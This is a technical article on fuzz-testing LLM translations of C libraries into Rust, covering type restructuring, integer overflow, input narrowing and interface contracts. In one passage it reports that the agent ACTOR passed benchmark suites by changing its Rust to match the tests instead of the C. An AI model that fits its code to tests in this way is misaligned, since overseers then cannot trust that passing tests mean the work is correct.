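In GPT-4o's translation of `csv_parse`, the callback receives a slice, which can be empty but not null. Hassnain found that it differed from the C in 12 of 360 cases. A harness that compared only the bytes of each field would probably have missed all 12, since both versions deliver zero bytes.

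RustAssure had no recorded verdict for `csv_parse`. It checks functions by symbolic execution, which runs code on symbols that each stand for many possible values. When it checks individual functions, it replaces every call through a function pointer with a stub, so it can't observe what a callback receives. It also tests libcsv as a whole, but that test lists only 37 inputs and reaches nine of them.

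RustAssure did catch a similar mistake in an argument. The C function `csv_write2` returns the length of its input if the output buffer is NULL, presumably so that a caller can find out how much space to allocate. Three of the four models replaced the buffer with a string slice, and their versions return 0 when the slice is empty. C distinguishes a NULL buffer from a buffer with no room, but an adapter for these Rust versions must pass an empty slice for both. With `Option<&mut [u8]>`, it could pass `None` for NULL and an empty slice for a buffer with no room.

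### Integer widths

Eight of the 48 defective functions that VERT accepted return a 64-bit integer in C. In six of them, the Rust function returns a 32-bit integer, which overflows. Hassnain used arguments from 0 to 512 for the integer functions, so the overflows don't need huge inputs.

A harness in Rust can't compare a 64-bit number with a 32-bit one without a cast, and it matters which side gets the cast:

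```rust
let same = c_ret as i32 == rs_ret;   // hides the overflow
let same = c_ret == rs_ret as i64;   // reports it
```

Suppose the C function multiplies 50,000 by 60,000 and returns 3,000,000,000. In a release build with default settings, the 32-bit Rust multiplication wraps to −1,294,967,296. The first line truncates the C result to 32 bits, which gives the same value, so the harness reports agreement. The second line widens the Rust result instead, so the values differ and the harness reports the error. A harness should always convert the narrower result to the wider type.

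If the harness calls the Rust function through a C declaration that still has a 64-bit return type, there is no compile error to prompt a cast. The upper half of the result may contain whatever was left in the register, and the harness may report differences that appear in some builds but not others. When this happens, the declared widths are worth checking before the translated arithmetic.

### Output parameters and error indicators

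C functions often return extra results by writing them through pointers, as `kv_parse` does with `out`. Rust functions can return several values together, and Hong and Ryu have a tool that automatically converts these pointer parameters into return values. The conversion is safe as long as the new return value holds everything the C function writes through the pointer, including what it writes when it fails.

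The function `u8next_` in the u8c library shows why a function's outputs matter even when it fails. It decodes the first character of a UTF-8 string, writes the character through a pointer named `ch`, and returns the number of bytes it used. If the encoding is invalid, it returns −1 and writes the string's first byte to `ch`. For the bytes 0xC2 0x41, the C version writes 0xC2, but the translations by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini write 0x02, a value left over from decoding. The library's unit tests miss this difference because they check only the return value for invalid strings, but Bai and Palit compared the output parameter too.

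These translations kept the output parameter. A more idiomatic translation might return `Option<(char, usize)>`, with `None` for invalid text. An adapter would then have no value to compare with 0xC2, so it would have to make one up or leave `ch` out of the comparison. Returning `Result<(char, usize), u8>` instead would keep the byte as the error value.

C libraries also report errors through state that remains after a call. For example, a C file stream has error indicators that the caller can check later, whereas Rust's standard library returns errors directly. *Forcrat* (Hong, 2025) converts the C style to the Rust style. It replaced 82% of the input and output calls, and all 32 programs with test suites still passed their tests. So the change needn't alter a program's behaviour, although ordinary tests may cause few reads or writes to fail. For a library that takes a C stream, the harness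 should read the indicators after each C call and compare them with the errors returned by the Rust version.

### Structures

A missing field is most harmful in a structure that C and Rust share in memory. On a typical 64-bit machine, `struct kv_pair` has `key` at byte 0, `key_len` at byte 8, `value` at byte 16 and `value_len` at byte 24. If a translator leaves `key_len` out of the Rust definition because it seems unnecessary, the later fields each start eight bytes earlier. A C harness will then read the pointer to the value as the key's length, and the value's length as the pointer to the value. If the value is empty, the harness will read its length of zero as a NULL pointer, and the value will appear to be missing.

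This kind of mistake usually causes a crash, often far from the faulty definition. But if the missing field is the last one and the harness never reads it, the mistake may go undetected. An easy precaution is to compare the size of each shared structure and the position of each field when building the harness, using `sizeof` and `offsetof` in C and `size_of` and `offset_of!` in Rust. The structures should have the same attributes in this comparison as in the release. RustAssure, for example, marks every Rust structure `repr(C, packed)` to line up the values for its check. `packed` removes the padding that C compilers normally insert between fields, so ordinary C code could read some fields from the wrong position.

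If the fields are private, the harness has to read them through functions that the Rust library provides. Copying fields one by one may not work even when they are accessible. *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries* (2026) describes this problem for translation from Go to Rust. An RSA private key in Go contains large integers and precomputed values that must be consistent with each other, and the Rust library arranges its keys differently, so the adapter can only build a valid key through each library's public functions.

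Adapters like this can have bugs of their own. In *Syzygy* (2024), a language model writes the code that converts C arguments into Rust ones. It is given helper functions for simple types and structures, and is told that it may have to adjust their output to fit the types the Rust code expects. The translator's assumptions can easily enter the check through these adjustments, so someone else should review them. The harness owner can also convert a generated C value to Rust and back without calling the library. If the value comes back different, the adapter or the Rust type has lost information.

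### Callbacks and missing functions

Rust code can take a closure where C takes a function pointer, and the harness can then log the calls on both sides and compare the logs. The comparison gets weaker if the translator replaces the callback with a returned list. Suppose a C parser passes three fields to its caller's callback and then finds an error in the fourth. A Rust version with the return type `Result<Vec<Field>, Error>` returns only the error, so the harness can't check whether it parsed the first three fields correctly. Returning the completed fields along with the error would fix this.

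Merging functions can prevent a harness from checking what happens between calls. A libcsv user passes data to `csv_parse` and then calls `csv_fini`, which flushes the last field. A translator might reasonably combine them into one function that takes a whole file, but the harness could then no longer stop in the middle of a field, check the results, and continue. `csv_fini` is worth testing separately because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both mistranslated it, overlooking that a `switch` case in C can fall through to the next while a `match` arm in Rust can't.

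A translator can also split functions. Rustine breaks up any C function that would fill more than half of the model's context window, which is the amount of text the model can process at once. The resulting helpers don't appear in the original header, but a harness based on that header still tests them when it calls the function they came from.

Some functions disappear because Rust makes them unnecessary. Rust frees a `Vec` automatically, so a Rust version of the library may not need `kv_free`, and the adapter can drop the Rust value where the harness would have called it. Other omissions may be accidents. To find them, the harness owner can list the functions in the C header and ask the translator to name the Rust code that replaces each one. If the Rust library exports C symbols, `nm -D --defined-only` on Linux lists them, so missing ones are easy to spot.

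### A test for information loss

The test for a restructured type is whether an adapter could reconstruct, from the Rust result alone, everything a C caller can see. That includes the return value, the contents of output structures, the difference between NULL and empty, any error indicators, and the sequence of callbacks, but not memory addresses.

In symbols, let *c*(*x*) be everything a C caller can see for the input *x*, and let *r*(*x*) be the Rust result. Information is lost if there are two inputs *x* and *y*, both with defined behaviour in C, such that

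*c*(*x*) ≠ *c*(*y*) but *r*(*x*) = *r*(*y*)

If such a pair exists, no function *M′* can convert the Rust result back to the C form, as the correctness equation requires, because it would have to turn one Rust result into two different C results.

The `HashMap` version of `kv_parse` fails on the inputs `a=1;b=2` and `b=2;a=1`. The C returns the pairs in a different order for each input, but the Rust returns maps with the same keys and values, which compare as equal. If the translation keeps the last value for a repeated key, the inputs `a=1;a=2` and `a=2` fail in the same way.

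More fuzzing won't reveal that the Rust version has lost the order of the pairs if the adapter converts the C pairs into a `HashMap` before comparing, because that conversion discards their order too. The adapter should convert the Rust map to C pairs instead. Whoever writes that conversion will find that the map doesn't contain enough information to fill `items` correctly, and will have to raise the problem with whoever chose the type.

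The adapter also mustn't use the original input to recover the key order. If it searched the text for each key, it would be doing part of the parser's job, and the harness would be testing the adapter.

A fuzzer can search for lost information before anyone has written a full adapter. It stores each Rust result in a table with the C result for the same input. If an equal Rust result appears later with a different C result, the Rust code has lost a distinction that the C code makes between those two inputs. The cause may be the Rust type or an ordinary bug in the Rust code, and either deserves attention. The search can't replace a normal comparison, because a translation that adds one to every answer is wrong but loses no information.

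This interface for `kv_parse` passes the test:

```rust
struct Pair {
    key: Vec<u8>,
    value: Option<Vec<u8>>,   // None if there was no '='
}

fn parse(buf: &[u8]) -> Result<Vec<Pair>, OutOfMemory>
```

The outer `Vec` preserves order and duplicates, and `None` distinguishes a NULL value from an empty one, so the adapter has enough information to fill a `struct kv`. The error type is needed because `kv_parse` returns −1 when memory runs out, whereas a Rust program that grows a `Vec` in the usual way normally aborts. Few harnesses test for running out of memory, so many teams would probably omit the error type and record the exception.

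A type that passes can still have a faulty implementation. For example, the Rust code might drop duplicate keys before filling the `Vec`, but the harness can catch that mistake.

A team may also accept a loss. If no program that uses the library depends on the order of the pairs, a map that keeps duplicates and missing values might be a better interface. The harness should then sort the pairs on both sides before comparing them, and still report every other difference. The reviewer should approve this exception before the translator starts its repair loop, because a request to ignore order is harder to judge once order is the only remaining failure.

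## Recognising narrowed inputs and edge cases turned into errors

Input narrowing occurs when a Rust translation refuses inputs on which the C library has defined behaviour, even if it gives the right answer for every input it accepts. When a restructured type loses information, there is still a Rust result to examine, but a refusal leaves only the C result. If the harness then moves on to the next input, its report omits the refusal.

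### Where the inputs go

Some inputs never reach the Rust function because its parameter type can't hold them. For example, a `&str` can't hold byte strings that aren't valid UTF-8. Or suppose a C function takes an `int` flag and treats every value except 1 and 2 as the default. If the translator replaces the `int` with an enum of three named modes, the adapter has no exact equivalent for 7. Good Rust style encourages this kind of change. When Okhravi and colleagues score the style of TRACTOR translations, they mark down integer flags where an enum would fit and give the top score to an API that is almost impossible to misuse. But existing C callers may pass values like 7 that have always worked.

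Other refusals happen inside the function, as an early return of `Err`. Schesch and Ernst, in *Agentic C to Rust translation*, report a C program that permits an empty city name and a Rust translation that prohibits it. The prompt for their translator, ACTOR, tells the model to reproduce the C's bugs and to keep its error checks in exactly the same order, so instructions alone don't prevent narrowing. (The order matters because an input with two faults gets the error code of whichever check comes first.)

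A Rust function can also reject an input by panicking, which normally stops the program with an error message. A common cause is the method `unwrap()`, which takes the value out of a `Result` or an `Option` and panics if there isn't one. *AdaTrans* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows a translation that uses `parse().unwrap()` to read the first line of its input as a single number. The program panicked on a test input whose first line was `3 3 3`. AdaTrans counts a panic as a failed test, so its repair loop tried to fix the translation. One attempt used `unwrap_or(0)`, which avoids the panic by treating unreadable text as zero, but it still failed the tests. A later attempt split the line at the spaces, read the numbers one by one and passed.

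Some harnesses would have counted that panic as a "safe abort" rather than a defect, on the assumption that Rust stopped where the C would have corrupted memory. This is sometimes true, but a panic is poor evidence for it. Of the 160 defects in Hassnain's re-test, 30 were crashes on inputs that the C handled without undefined behaviour.

The build profile can affect whether the translated Rust panics. By default, Rust panics on integer overflow in debug builds but lets the number wrap around in release builds. Two of the crashes that Hassnain found in FLOURINE's translations disappeared in the other build profile. The harness should therefore test the build that the team will release.

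An input can also be missing because the generator never produces it. AdaTrans uses hand-written scripts that encode the constraints of each programming problem and generate between 10 and 200 test cases, usually 100. One script picks two squares of a chessboard at random, with no special treatment of edge cases. A translation might mishandle an input where both squares are the same, and there is about a 21% chance that 100 draws include no such input.

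Finally, the harness may run the input on both versions and compare the results only if both succeed:

```rust
if let (Ok(c), Ok(rs)) = (&c_result, &rs_result) {
    assert_eq!(c, rs);
}
```

A correctness check that compares outputs only when both versions succeed skips errors, which have no output to compare, and so misses every input that only the Rust version rejects. If the adapter converts both sides to the same `Result` type, `assert_eq!(c_result, rs_result)` is shorter and reports these inputs. The same filter is appropriate for measuring speed, and the 2024 user study *Translating C To Rust* timed only the test cases on which both versions exited normally with the same output.

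If the harness returns early, before it calls the C library, the fuzzer also gets no coverage from the C code on that input. It is then unlikely to build on the input and may never find related ones. Low coverage of the C code can be a sign of this problem.

### Counting acceptance as an output

The `kv_parse` described earlier accepts every input unless memory runs out. Suppose a stricter version also returns −1 when a key is empty, as in `=1`. Its Rust translation takes bytes, but returns `Err` if they aren't valid UTF-8 or if a key has no `=`. Suppose a harness runs both versions on 10,000 generated inputs, and the C version accepts 6,000. The Rust version returns `Err` on 2,400 of those and on all 4,000 that the C version rejects.

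| | Rust accepts | Rust returns `Err` | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C accepts | 3,600 | 2,400 | 6,000 |
| C rejects | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | 3,600 | 6,400 | 10,000 |

Suppose that the two versions also produce the same pairs for all 3,600 inputs that both accept. A harness that compares only those inputs will report 100% agreement. If it also treats acceptance as an output, it will report agreement on those 3,600 inputs and on the 4,000 that both reject, which is 7,600 of 10,000, or 76%.

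The 76% is still a bit high because it includes the 4,000 shared rejections. A Rust function that returned `Err` for everything would score 40% on the same inputs. The score also depends on the generator. If the C accepted only 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs and the Rust still rejected 40% of those, they would agree on 9,600 inputs, or 96%. The top row of the table shows that the Rust accepts 3,600 of the 6,000 inputs that the C accepts, or 60%, and adding invalid inputs doesn't change this figure. A report should give all four cells, since no single percentage can replace them.

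The lower left cell counts inputs that the C rejects and the Rust accepts. It is zero here, but a translation without the check for empty keys would add inputs to it. Such a check may protect the rest of a program from bad data, so these inputs deserve as much attention as inputs that only the Rust rejects.

Inputs that both versions reject can also hide a mistake. Some of the 4,000 inputs may contain both an empty key and invalid UTF-8. If the translator forgot the check for empty keys, the Rust would still reject these inputs because of the UTF-8, and they would count as agreement. Once someone fixes the UTF-8 handling, the Rust will accept them. This is a reason to replay every saved input after a repair, including those that had counted as agreement. If the C has more than one error code, comparing the codes would catch some of these cases earlier.

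The harness should record panics in a separate column from returned errors. A caller can handle a return value of −1 and continue, but in current versions of Rust a panic that reaches the boundary of an `extern "C"` function aborts the whole process. If the harness records both as "failed", a panic on an input that the C library rejects will look like agreement between the two libraries.

A fuzz harness that aborts at the first difference can't supply the counts for the table, so the harness owner can replay the saved corpus through a version that counts outcomes and continues. The counts describe only that corpus, which a coverage-guided fuzzer fills with unusual inputs, so 2,400 refusals in 10,000 inputs doesn't mean users would see an error about a quarter of the time.

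### Refusals in released translations

ACTOR has the most examples, with 57 defects in the translations that Hassnain tested. ACTOR had accepted 14 translations whose only fault was in reading numbers, nine that crashed on input that wasn't valid UTF-8 or that lacked an expected token, and three with other faults, such as a different spelling of NaN.

The number parsing defects come from a difference between the standard libraries. C functions such as `scanf` and `strtol` skip leading spaces, read as many characters as form a number, and stop. Rust's `str::parse` requires the whole string to be a number. For 64-bit decimal integers, the results differ as follows:

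| Text | C's `strtol` | Rust's `str::parse` |
|---|---|---|
| `12` | 12 | 12 |
| ` 12` | 12 | Error |
| `3.14` | 3, leaving `.14` unread | Error |
| `12abc` | 12, leaving `abc` unread | Error |
| Empty string | 0 | Error |
| `99999999999999999999` | The largest `long`, with `errno` set | Error |

If a model translates `strtol` as `str::parse`, the result is ordinary Rust that passes tests with cleanly formatted numbers. Missing tokens cause a similar problem. When `scanf` is called to read two numbers and the input has only one, it leaves the second variable unchanged, so a C program that initialised the variable can continue. A Rust translation that calls `unwrap()` on the missing token panics.

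The re-test covered 149 ACTOR translations, 61 of programs and 88 of libraries, so the 36 defective ones don't give a defect rate for libraries. Number parsing is probably a bigger problem in programs, which receive their numbers as text, than in library functions with integer parameters. But a library that parses a text format has the same problem as a program.

The Rust translation of Google's Zopfli compression library in *Syzygy* mishandles empty input. The C code uses a do-while loop, which runs its body once before checking whether to continue, so it always writes a final block. The Rust code writes nothing and reports no error, so a user might not notice until a decompressor failed on the empty file.

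*Syzygy*'s final test used a million random inputs of between 10 and 10 million characters, so it never tried an empty input. It covered 95% of the lines in the C code and 83% of the branches. Because it compared only compression ratios, it also couldn't detect outputs that had the same size but different contents. The test did expose a bug that the 26 inputs used during translation had not. Some of the million inputs made the Rust panic, and *Syzygy*'s developers traced the panics to a call that passed a whole vector instead of the part in use. They could easily have missed the bug if they had dismissed the panics as safe aborts.

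The AdaTrans program that panics when *n* is 1 had passed a test suite whose generated inputs, according to Liu and colleagues, cover boundary conditions such as minimum array lengths. AdaTrans's check was otherwise fairly good. Of the system's nine defective translations, it had counted only this one as solved.

Another system in the re-test, RustMap, produced a version of the compression program bzip2 that panics on a one-byte input. Very small inputs are quick to test, so a harness owner should add them by hand instead of waiting for a random generator to produce them. A starting set for `kv_parse` could include the empty buffer, each of the 256 single bytes, a lone `=`, a lone `;`, and a key with no value. Hassnain's fixed set is a good model for programs that read files. It has empty, text, binary, multibyte, NUL-delimited and large files, and some runs used a missing file or a directory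 instead.

Narrowing isn't unique to language models. In April 2024, undergraduates on a computer security course translated eight C programs of 322 to 536 lines into safe Rust for *Translating C To Rust*. Most of the students were new to Rust. They could use any tools, and nearly all tried a language model, but 20 of the 33 participants found its code error-prone and hard to debug. They tested their own work, mostly with tests that covered at least 85% of the lines in the C program.

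The study then ran the fuzzer AFL++ on each C program for an hour and compared the C and Rust versions on up to 300 of the resulting inputs. None of the 31 finished translations was fully equivalent to the C. They differed from it on 68% of the inputs on average, and the best one differed on 37%. The study sorted the differences into three groups:

- Encoding errors, often because Rust's text functions assume UTF-8 and a program stopped on other bytes.
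- Runtime safety aborts, where a Rust check on an array index or a missing value stopped the program.
- Logical differences, where both versions finished normally but gave different outputs.

The 68% isn't a defect rate, because the study kept inputs on which the C had undefined behaviour, and some of the safety aborts are what a translation to Rust is supposed to produce. The encoding errors may also be harmless for users who only supply UTF-8. For a harness owner, the more useful finding is that people made the same mistakes. Nearly all the translations of the compression library shoco failed on about the same 38% of its inputs, and nearly all the translations of `test` failed on about the same half. Comparing two independent translations could therefore miss many errors that a comparison with the C would find.

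The students could have avoided the encoding errors in safe Rust. On Linux, the types `OsString` and `OsStr` can hold file names and arguments that aren't valid UTF-8. The study found that the developers of uutils, a mature Rust version of the GNU command-line tools, used these types, but none of the students did.

### Which refusals are justified

The strongest reason to refuse an input is that the C code handles it dangerously. *Translating C To Rust* included two libraries with three known memory vulnerabilities between them, and every translation removed all three. One was an out-of-bounds array access in shoco, listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. On an input that triggers it, the Rust versions stop with a runtime error. Counting this as a failure would penalise the translation for the memory safety it was meant to provide.

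*Syzygy* defines a successful translation as one that uses no unsafe Rust and produces the same outputs as the C on the test inputs. These requirements can conflict, so the definition allows the Rust to panic when the C does something unsafe on a test input.

Hassnain's exclusions for undefined behaviour and documented preconditions have a similar effect. A typical precondition is that the array passed to a binary search must be sorted. The C code may run on an unsorted array without undefined behaviour, but the result is undocumented.

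Preconditions are partly a matter of judgement. For instance, Hassnain ignored differences on ranges whose minimum exceeds their maximum, but FLOURINE's fuzzer counts them. One of the two disagreements in the re-test over what to count also concerned a precondition.

TRACTOR's rule, to match the compiled C even where its behaviour is undefined, can lead to a different verdict from Hassnain's. For example, the C function `atoi` converts text to an `int`, but `4294967297` doesn't fit in a 32-bit `int`. The standard leaves the behaviour undefined in this case, though a typical 64-bit Linux system returns 1. The Rust should therefore return 1 under TRACTOR's rule, while Hassnain's would allow it to return anything or refuse the input.

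The two approaches differ less in practice than they seem to, because TRACTOR's automated scoring skips test vectors marked as involving undefined behaviour. The evaluators assess those vectors separately and informally. This depends on someone noticing the undefined behaviour and marking it. Schesch and Ernst attribute three of ACTOR's failures on the TRACTOR benchmark to undefined behaviour in the C code, including an `atoi` call on an out-of-range number, which suggests that some vectors were unmarked, at least in the version they used.

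Hassnain's approach, by contrast, can exclude too much. The null-pointer arithmetic in `uniq` is normally harmless, but it happens on every input. Applying the rule strictly to a library with a fault like this would leave the harness nothing to compare. With the reviewer's approval, the harness owner can correct the harmless fault in a copy of the C code and use that copy as the oracle.

Even when a translation should refuse a dangerous input, how it should do so is a separate question. Okhravi and colleagues consider a silent change in behaviour the worst way to handle undefined behaviour. They would rather preserve the undefined behaviour, which gives up some safety but matches the C. Another option is to add an error, explicitly or through Rust's built-in checks, and they leave open which of the two is best. Their main worry is that a program's behaviour will change without a developer's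 involvement, as happens when a translation skips a dangerous record and returns success. For a library that will replace the C in an existing program, a documented error code is usually the best choice, because a panic could let one malformed message stop a whole server.

None of this justifies rejecting input that the C handles safely. Rejecting the byte 0xFF in `kv_parse` doesn't make the Rust safer, because the C can process that byte without any memory error. Rejecting ` 12` doesn't make it safer either.

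Schesch and Ernst defend some of ACTOR's differences on other grounds. In two cases, the Rust reported an error for nonsensical input that C's `sscanf` had accepted because it began with a valid number. They call the Rust behaviour "arguably better" and say the same of the ban on empty city names. They also point out that the C programmer never specified whether the old behaviour was intentional. Their point about quality is fair, and many maintainers would probably prefer the stricter version. But an improvement and a mistake look the same in a harness, and to a caller whose file no longer loads. The translator should reproduce the C, and the maintainers can tighten the rules later as a separate change.

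### Classifying a refusal

When the Rust refuses an input that the C accepted, the harness owner can classify the refusal as follows.

1. **Save the input and reproduce the refusal in the release build.** Record whether it came from the adapter, an `Err` or a panic. If the adapter couldn't construct the Rust argument, count that as a refusal by the translation, unless the adapter itself is faulty.
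2. **Check the C for undefined behaviour on that input.** The tests that Hassnain used are suitable, but a clean run isn't conclusive. Hassnain had to exclude two candidate defects in ACTOR's translations by hand, one of them because the C read old data from the stack and the sanitizers missed it. If the behaviour is undefined, the refusal is acceptable as long as the caller can see it. Log the input separately.
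3. **Look for a precondition that the input breaks.** It must appear in the C library's own documentation, comments or names. A condition that the translator added to the Rust documentation doesn't count, because a translator could excuse any refusal that way.
4. **Treat every other refusal as input narrowing.** The harness should report it as a failure and give the translator the input and both results.
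5. **Let the reviewer approve exceptions.** An exception should describe the inputs precisely and name the error that the Rust must return. The harness can then check for that error, and the report should still list the exception as a difference from the C.

After each repair, the owner should replay the saved inputs, count how many fall into each class, and compare the counts with those from the previous run to see whether refusals have replaced other failures.

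The following refusals show how the classes apply:

| Refused input | Behaviour of the C | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The byte 0xFF in `kv_parse` | Defined | Input narrowing |
| ` 12` where the C calls `scanf` | Defined | Input narrowing |
| A number too large for `atoi` | Undefined | Acceptable if visible |
| An input that makes shoco read outside an array | Undefined | Acceptable if visible |
| An unsorted array in a binary search | Defined, but the documentation requires a sorted array | Broken precondition |
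| An empty city name that the reviewer agreed to prohibit | Defined | Approved exception |

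## Fixing the interface before translation starts

Most of the interface changes described so far came from translators that chose the types while writing the code. Under an interface contract, someone fixes the interface before translation starts, and the translator must implement it unchanged. The harness owner can then write the harness before any Rust exists, and later repairs can't change the functions the harness calls.

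The contract can be the C library's ABI, a safe Rust interface that people write, or one that a tool infers from the C code. A team can also put a safe Rust core behind wrappers with C signatures, but the tests may then pass without running the core.

### Keeping the C ABI

The C ABI needs no design work, because the compiled library already defines it. TRACTOR uses this interface for its library test cases. Okhravi and colleagues let translators reorganise executables freely as long as input and output behaviour stays the same, but a translated library must keep the C symbols and signatures. The Rust can then replace the C in an existing program one library at a time.

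Some established Rust libraries also keep their interfaces compatible with existing C libraries. Aas (2025), in *Compatibility with C is Key for Memory Safe Software*, gives the examples of zlib-rs, which works with programs written for the C compression library zlib, and the video decoder rav1d, which keeps the interface of its C predecessor, dav1d. The encryption library Rustls has a native Rust API, a C version of that API, and a layer that imitates OpenSSL 3, which may let some programs switch without recompiling.

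The instructions to the translator have to say that C code must be able to call the library. When Schesch and Ernst gave ACTOR its prompt for executables on library tasks, only 4 of 149 cases passed. The agent wrote ordinary Rust that compiled but had no symbols for C code to call. With the library prompt, 59 of 61 executables still passed.

A script can check most of this contract. On Linux, the following commands print every symbol that the C library exports and the Rust library lacks:

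```sh
nm -D --defined-only libkv_c.so  | awk '{print $3}' | sort > c.txt
nm -D --defined-only libkv_rs.so | awk '{print $3}' | sort > rs.txt
comm -23 c.txt rs.txt
```

The list of functions should come from the compiled C library rather than the header text, because C macros can rename them. In the cryptographic library SPHINCS+, a macro turns `crypto_sign_keypair` into `SPX_crypto_sign_keypair`. ACTOR at first exported the name without the prefix, so Schesch and Ernst added a warning about such macros to its prompt.

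Matching names don't guarantee matching types. The tool bindgen reads a C header and writes the equivalent Rust declarations, and the harness owner can have the Rust compiler compare them with the translation. For `kv_parse`, the owner adds a file like this to the translated code:

```rust
use std::ffi::{c_char, c_int};
use crate::c_api::kv;   // struct kv, as bindgen declares it

const _: unsafe extern "C" fn(*const c_char, usize, *mut kv) -> c_int
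    = crate::kv_parse;
```

The last statement assigns the translated function to a constant whose type is the C signature. It compiles only if the argument and return types all match, so a narrower integer or a reference in place of a pointer stops the build. bindgen normally also generates checks on the size of each structure and the position of each field. These checks cover the translation only if it uses bindgen's structures instead of its own.

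A C library can declare the same function in conflicting ways. SPHINCS+ declares `randombytes` in two files, returning `int` in one and nothing in the other. C2Rust, a tool that translates C line by line without a language model, copied both declarations. The resulting Rust compiled, but all 128 configurations of the library failed their tests. The owner should settle such conflicts before generating the contract.

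The main drawback of keeping the ABI is unsafe code. Schesch and Ernst classed about half of ACTOR's Rust on the TRACTOR benchmark as unsafe, compared with 1% on CRUST-Bench, where the interface is safe Rust. The two benchmarks contain different programs, so the interface may not explain the whole gap. Schesch and Ernst traced 1,648 of 14,791 unsafe constructs directly to preserving the ABI, and they believe the requirement indirectly caused most of the others.

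Tools that try to remove unsafe code after translation face the same requirement. Crown changed nothing in TRACTOR's smaller test cases, because the exported signatures need raw pointers. C2SaferRust, which uses a language model to make C2Rust's output safer, changed signatures, for example from `*mut c_char` to `&[u8]`. Its libraries then failed to link against the harness. Its output passed 154 of 338 test cases, down from 204 for the original C2Rust output.

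A translation can also satisfy every one of these checks and still narrow its inputs. A `kv_parse` that returns −1 for any buffer containing the byte 0xFF has the right name, types and layout. The contract therefore needs a written part as well, which should state:

- which inputs each function accepts, and which pointers may be NULL
- who frees each piece of memory, and with which function
- how long a returned pointer stays valid
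- what each error code means, and what the function writes to its outputs when it fails.

The header for `kv_parse`, for instance, doesn't show whether `buf` may be NULL when `len` is 0. Someone has to find out from the C code or its callers, preferably before the fuzzer finds the case and people argue about whether it counts as a bug.

### A safe Rust interface written by people

A library that only Rust programs will use has no need for a C ABI. People can instead write the Rust types and function signatures and leave the bodies for the translator. Khatry, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CRUST-Bench*, did this for 100 C repositories with an average of 958 lines of code. Four of them wrote the interfaces as follows:

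1. Convert the C structures and enums into safe Rust types.
2. Write the function signatures, including which arguments the function borrows and which it takes over.
3. Fill every body with `unimplemented!()`, a placeholder that compiles but panics if anything calls it, so that the compiler can check the signatures by themselves.
4. Adapt the project's C tests to call the Rust interface.
5. Compile the interface and tests together.

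The 299 interface files contain 3,085 functions. More than half of the functions take references, and 30% take mutable ones, so the annotators had to make many decisions about ownership that the C declarations leave open. The work took about an hour and a half per project, or around three minutes per function, including the tests. That is little time compared with debugging an interface after translation. The first author then reviewed all 100 projects, and the annotators implemented 20 of them in full to check that code could satisfy the interface and pass the tests.

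The 2025 model scores are now out of date. In 2026, Schesch and Ernst ran ACTOR on 87 of the projects. It passed 56 without seeing the benchmark's tests and 82 when it could use them for repair, so the 82 isn't a held-out score. A single request to GPT-5.4 passed 50.

Schesch and Ernst left out the other 13 projects because their test suites contained errors, such as requirements that safe Rust can't meet. They reported the errors, and Khatry and colleagues have since fixed them. Another 21 suites expected values that a faithful translation wouldn't produce. For example, the C library Simple_Config prints a newline after each entry, and its own test compares only the beginning of the text. The benchmark's Rust test requires an exact match with a string without the newline, so a translation that copies the C fails. ACTOR passed all 21 suites once it could read the tests, which means it changed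 its Rust to match the tests instead of the C. Schesch and Ernst were explaining their own system's failures, but they compared each failing test with the C and ran the C in several cases.

Some faults are in the interfaces. Chen and colleagues, who built the inference tool &inator, compared its output with several of the hand-written interfaces and found that they mostly matched. Some differences matter to a fuzz harness. The last row comes from Schesch and Ernst.

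| Project | Hand-written interface | Effect on a harness |
|---|---|---|
| leftpad | Omits the parameter `dest_sz`, presumably the size of the output buffer | Can't test a buffer that is too small |
| leftpad, amp | Uses text types where the C has bytes | Can't pass bytes that aren't valid UTF-8 |
| rbtree | Omits the `nil` field that marks a missing node, and uses `Option` | Can't compare the field, which is probably harmless |
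| Math_Library_in_C | Uses 64-bit floats, although the C accumulates in 80-bit precision | Small differences appear in a faithful translation |

&inator's byte arrays are better than the text types in leftpad and amp for checking a translation against the C, though Chen and colleagues call the byte arrays less idiomatic. This matters most for amp's message decoder, which a fuzzer should test with malformed messages.

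The people who write an interface can therefore narrow it just as a translator can, and the mistake is then harder to notice because every translation shares it. A trial implementation helps, but for a single library that means translating it by hand. It takes less work to have each Rust function call the C library. For `kv_parse`, the function would call the C, copy the pairs into a `Vec<Pair>` and free the C structure. The harness owner then runs the planned harness to compare the C library with this forwarding version. A difference, or an input that the adapter can't pass on, reveals a fault in the interface or the adapter before translation starts. Running the planned tests on the forwarding version would also have exposed the Simple_Config test. The trial can't show that safe Rust can implement the interface, though, because the forwarding functions use unsafe calls.

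### An interface inferred from the C

Chen and colleagues built &inator to choose the Rust types automatically. It treats the type of each structure field, parameter, return value and global variable as an unknown and turns the C program into logical constraints on those unknowns. A general-purpose solver called Z3 then looks for types that satisfy all the constraints. The constraints make sure that:

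- the types fit together wherever the program assigns a value or passes an argument
- the Rust can copy, share and change data wherever the C does
- the result obeys Rust's rules on ownership and borrowing.

In the linked-list program from Chen and colleagues' paper, for example, `push` allocates a node, links it into the list and returns. If the list only borrowed the node, Rust would free the node when `push` returned, leaving a dangling reference in the list. The borrowing constraints rule that out, so the `next` field must own the node it points to. Other constraints come from `main`, which holds a reference into the list when it calls `replace_first`, so the links also need `RefCell`.

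Chen and colleagues call an interface *correct* if some safe Rust program could use it and preserve the C program's behaviour. A correct interface always exists, because `Rc<RefCell<T>>` can replace any C pointer, but an interface made only of those types would be slow and awkward. They call a correct interface *precise* if its types rank best among the correct options. &inator ranks them by first minimising the number of places where code can change data through a shared reference, then preferring less permissive pointer types, then types with less run-time overhead, and finally fewer arrays.

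Two exceptions in the definition of correctness affect fuzzing. A translation that follows the interface is allowed to leak memory, and to panic when two parts of the program borrow the same `RefCell` in conflicting ways. If the C handles the same input without trouble, the harness will report the panic as a defect, and it may be impossible to remove the panic by changing only the function bodies. The owner would then have to change the interface.

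&inator needs the whole program, including the callers. A library doesn't include its callers, so &inator also needs client tests, and these influence the contract. If no test keeps two pointers to the same node, &inator may choose a type that doesn't allow it, and a real caller that does so may not be able to use the Rust interface. The client tests should therefore include the library's more unusual uses.

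The tool doesn't yet support function pointers, unions, variadic functions, multithreaded programs, or `void *` pointers converted to more than one other type. Those limits exclude a parser like libcsv, which reports results through callbacks. Chen and colleagues also had to replace three programs they had chosen for their speed tests, because the programs used too many function pointers and `void *` conversions. They edited others to remove unsupported features.

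Solving the constraints can take hours:

| Program | Lines of C | Average solving time |
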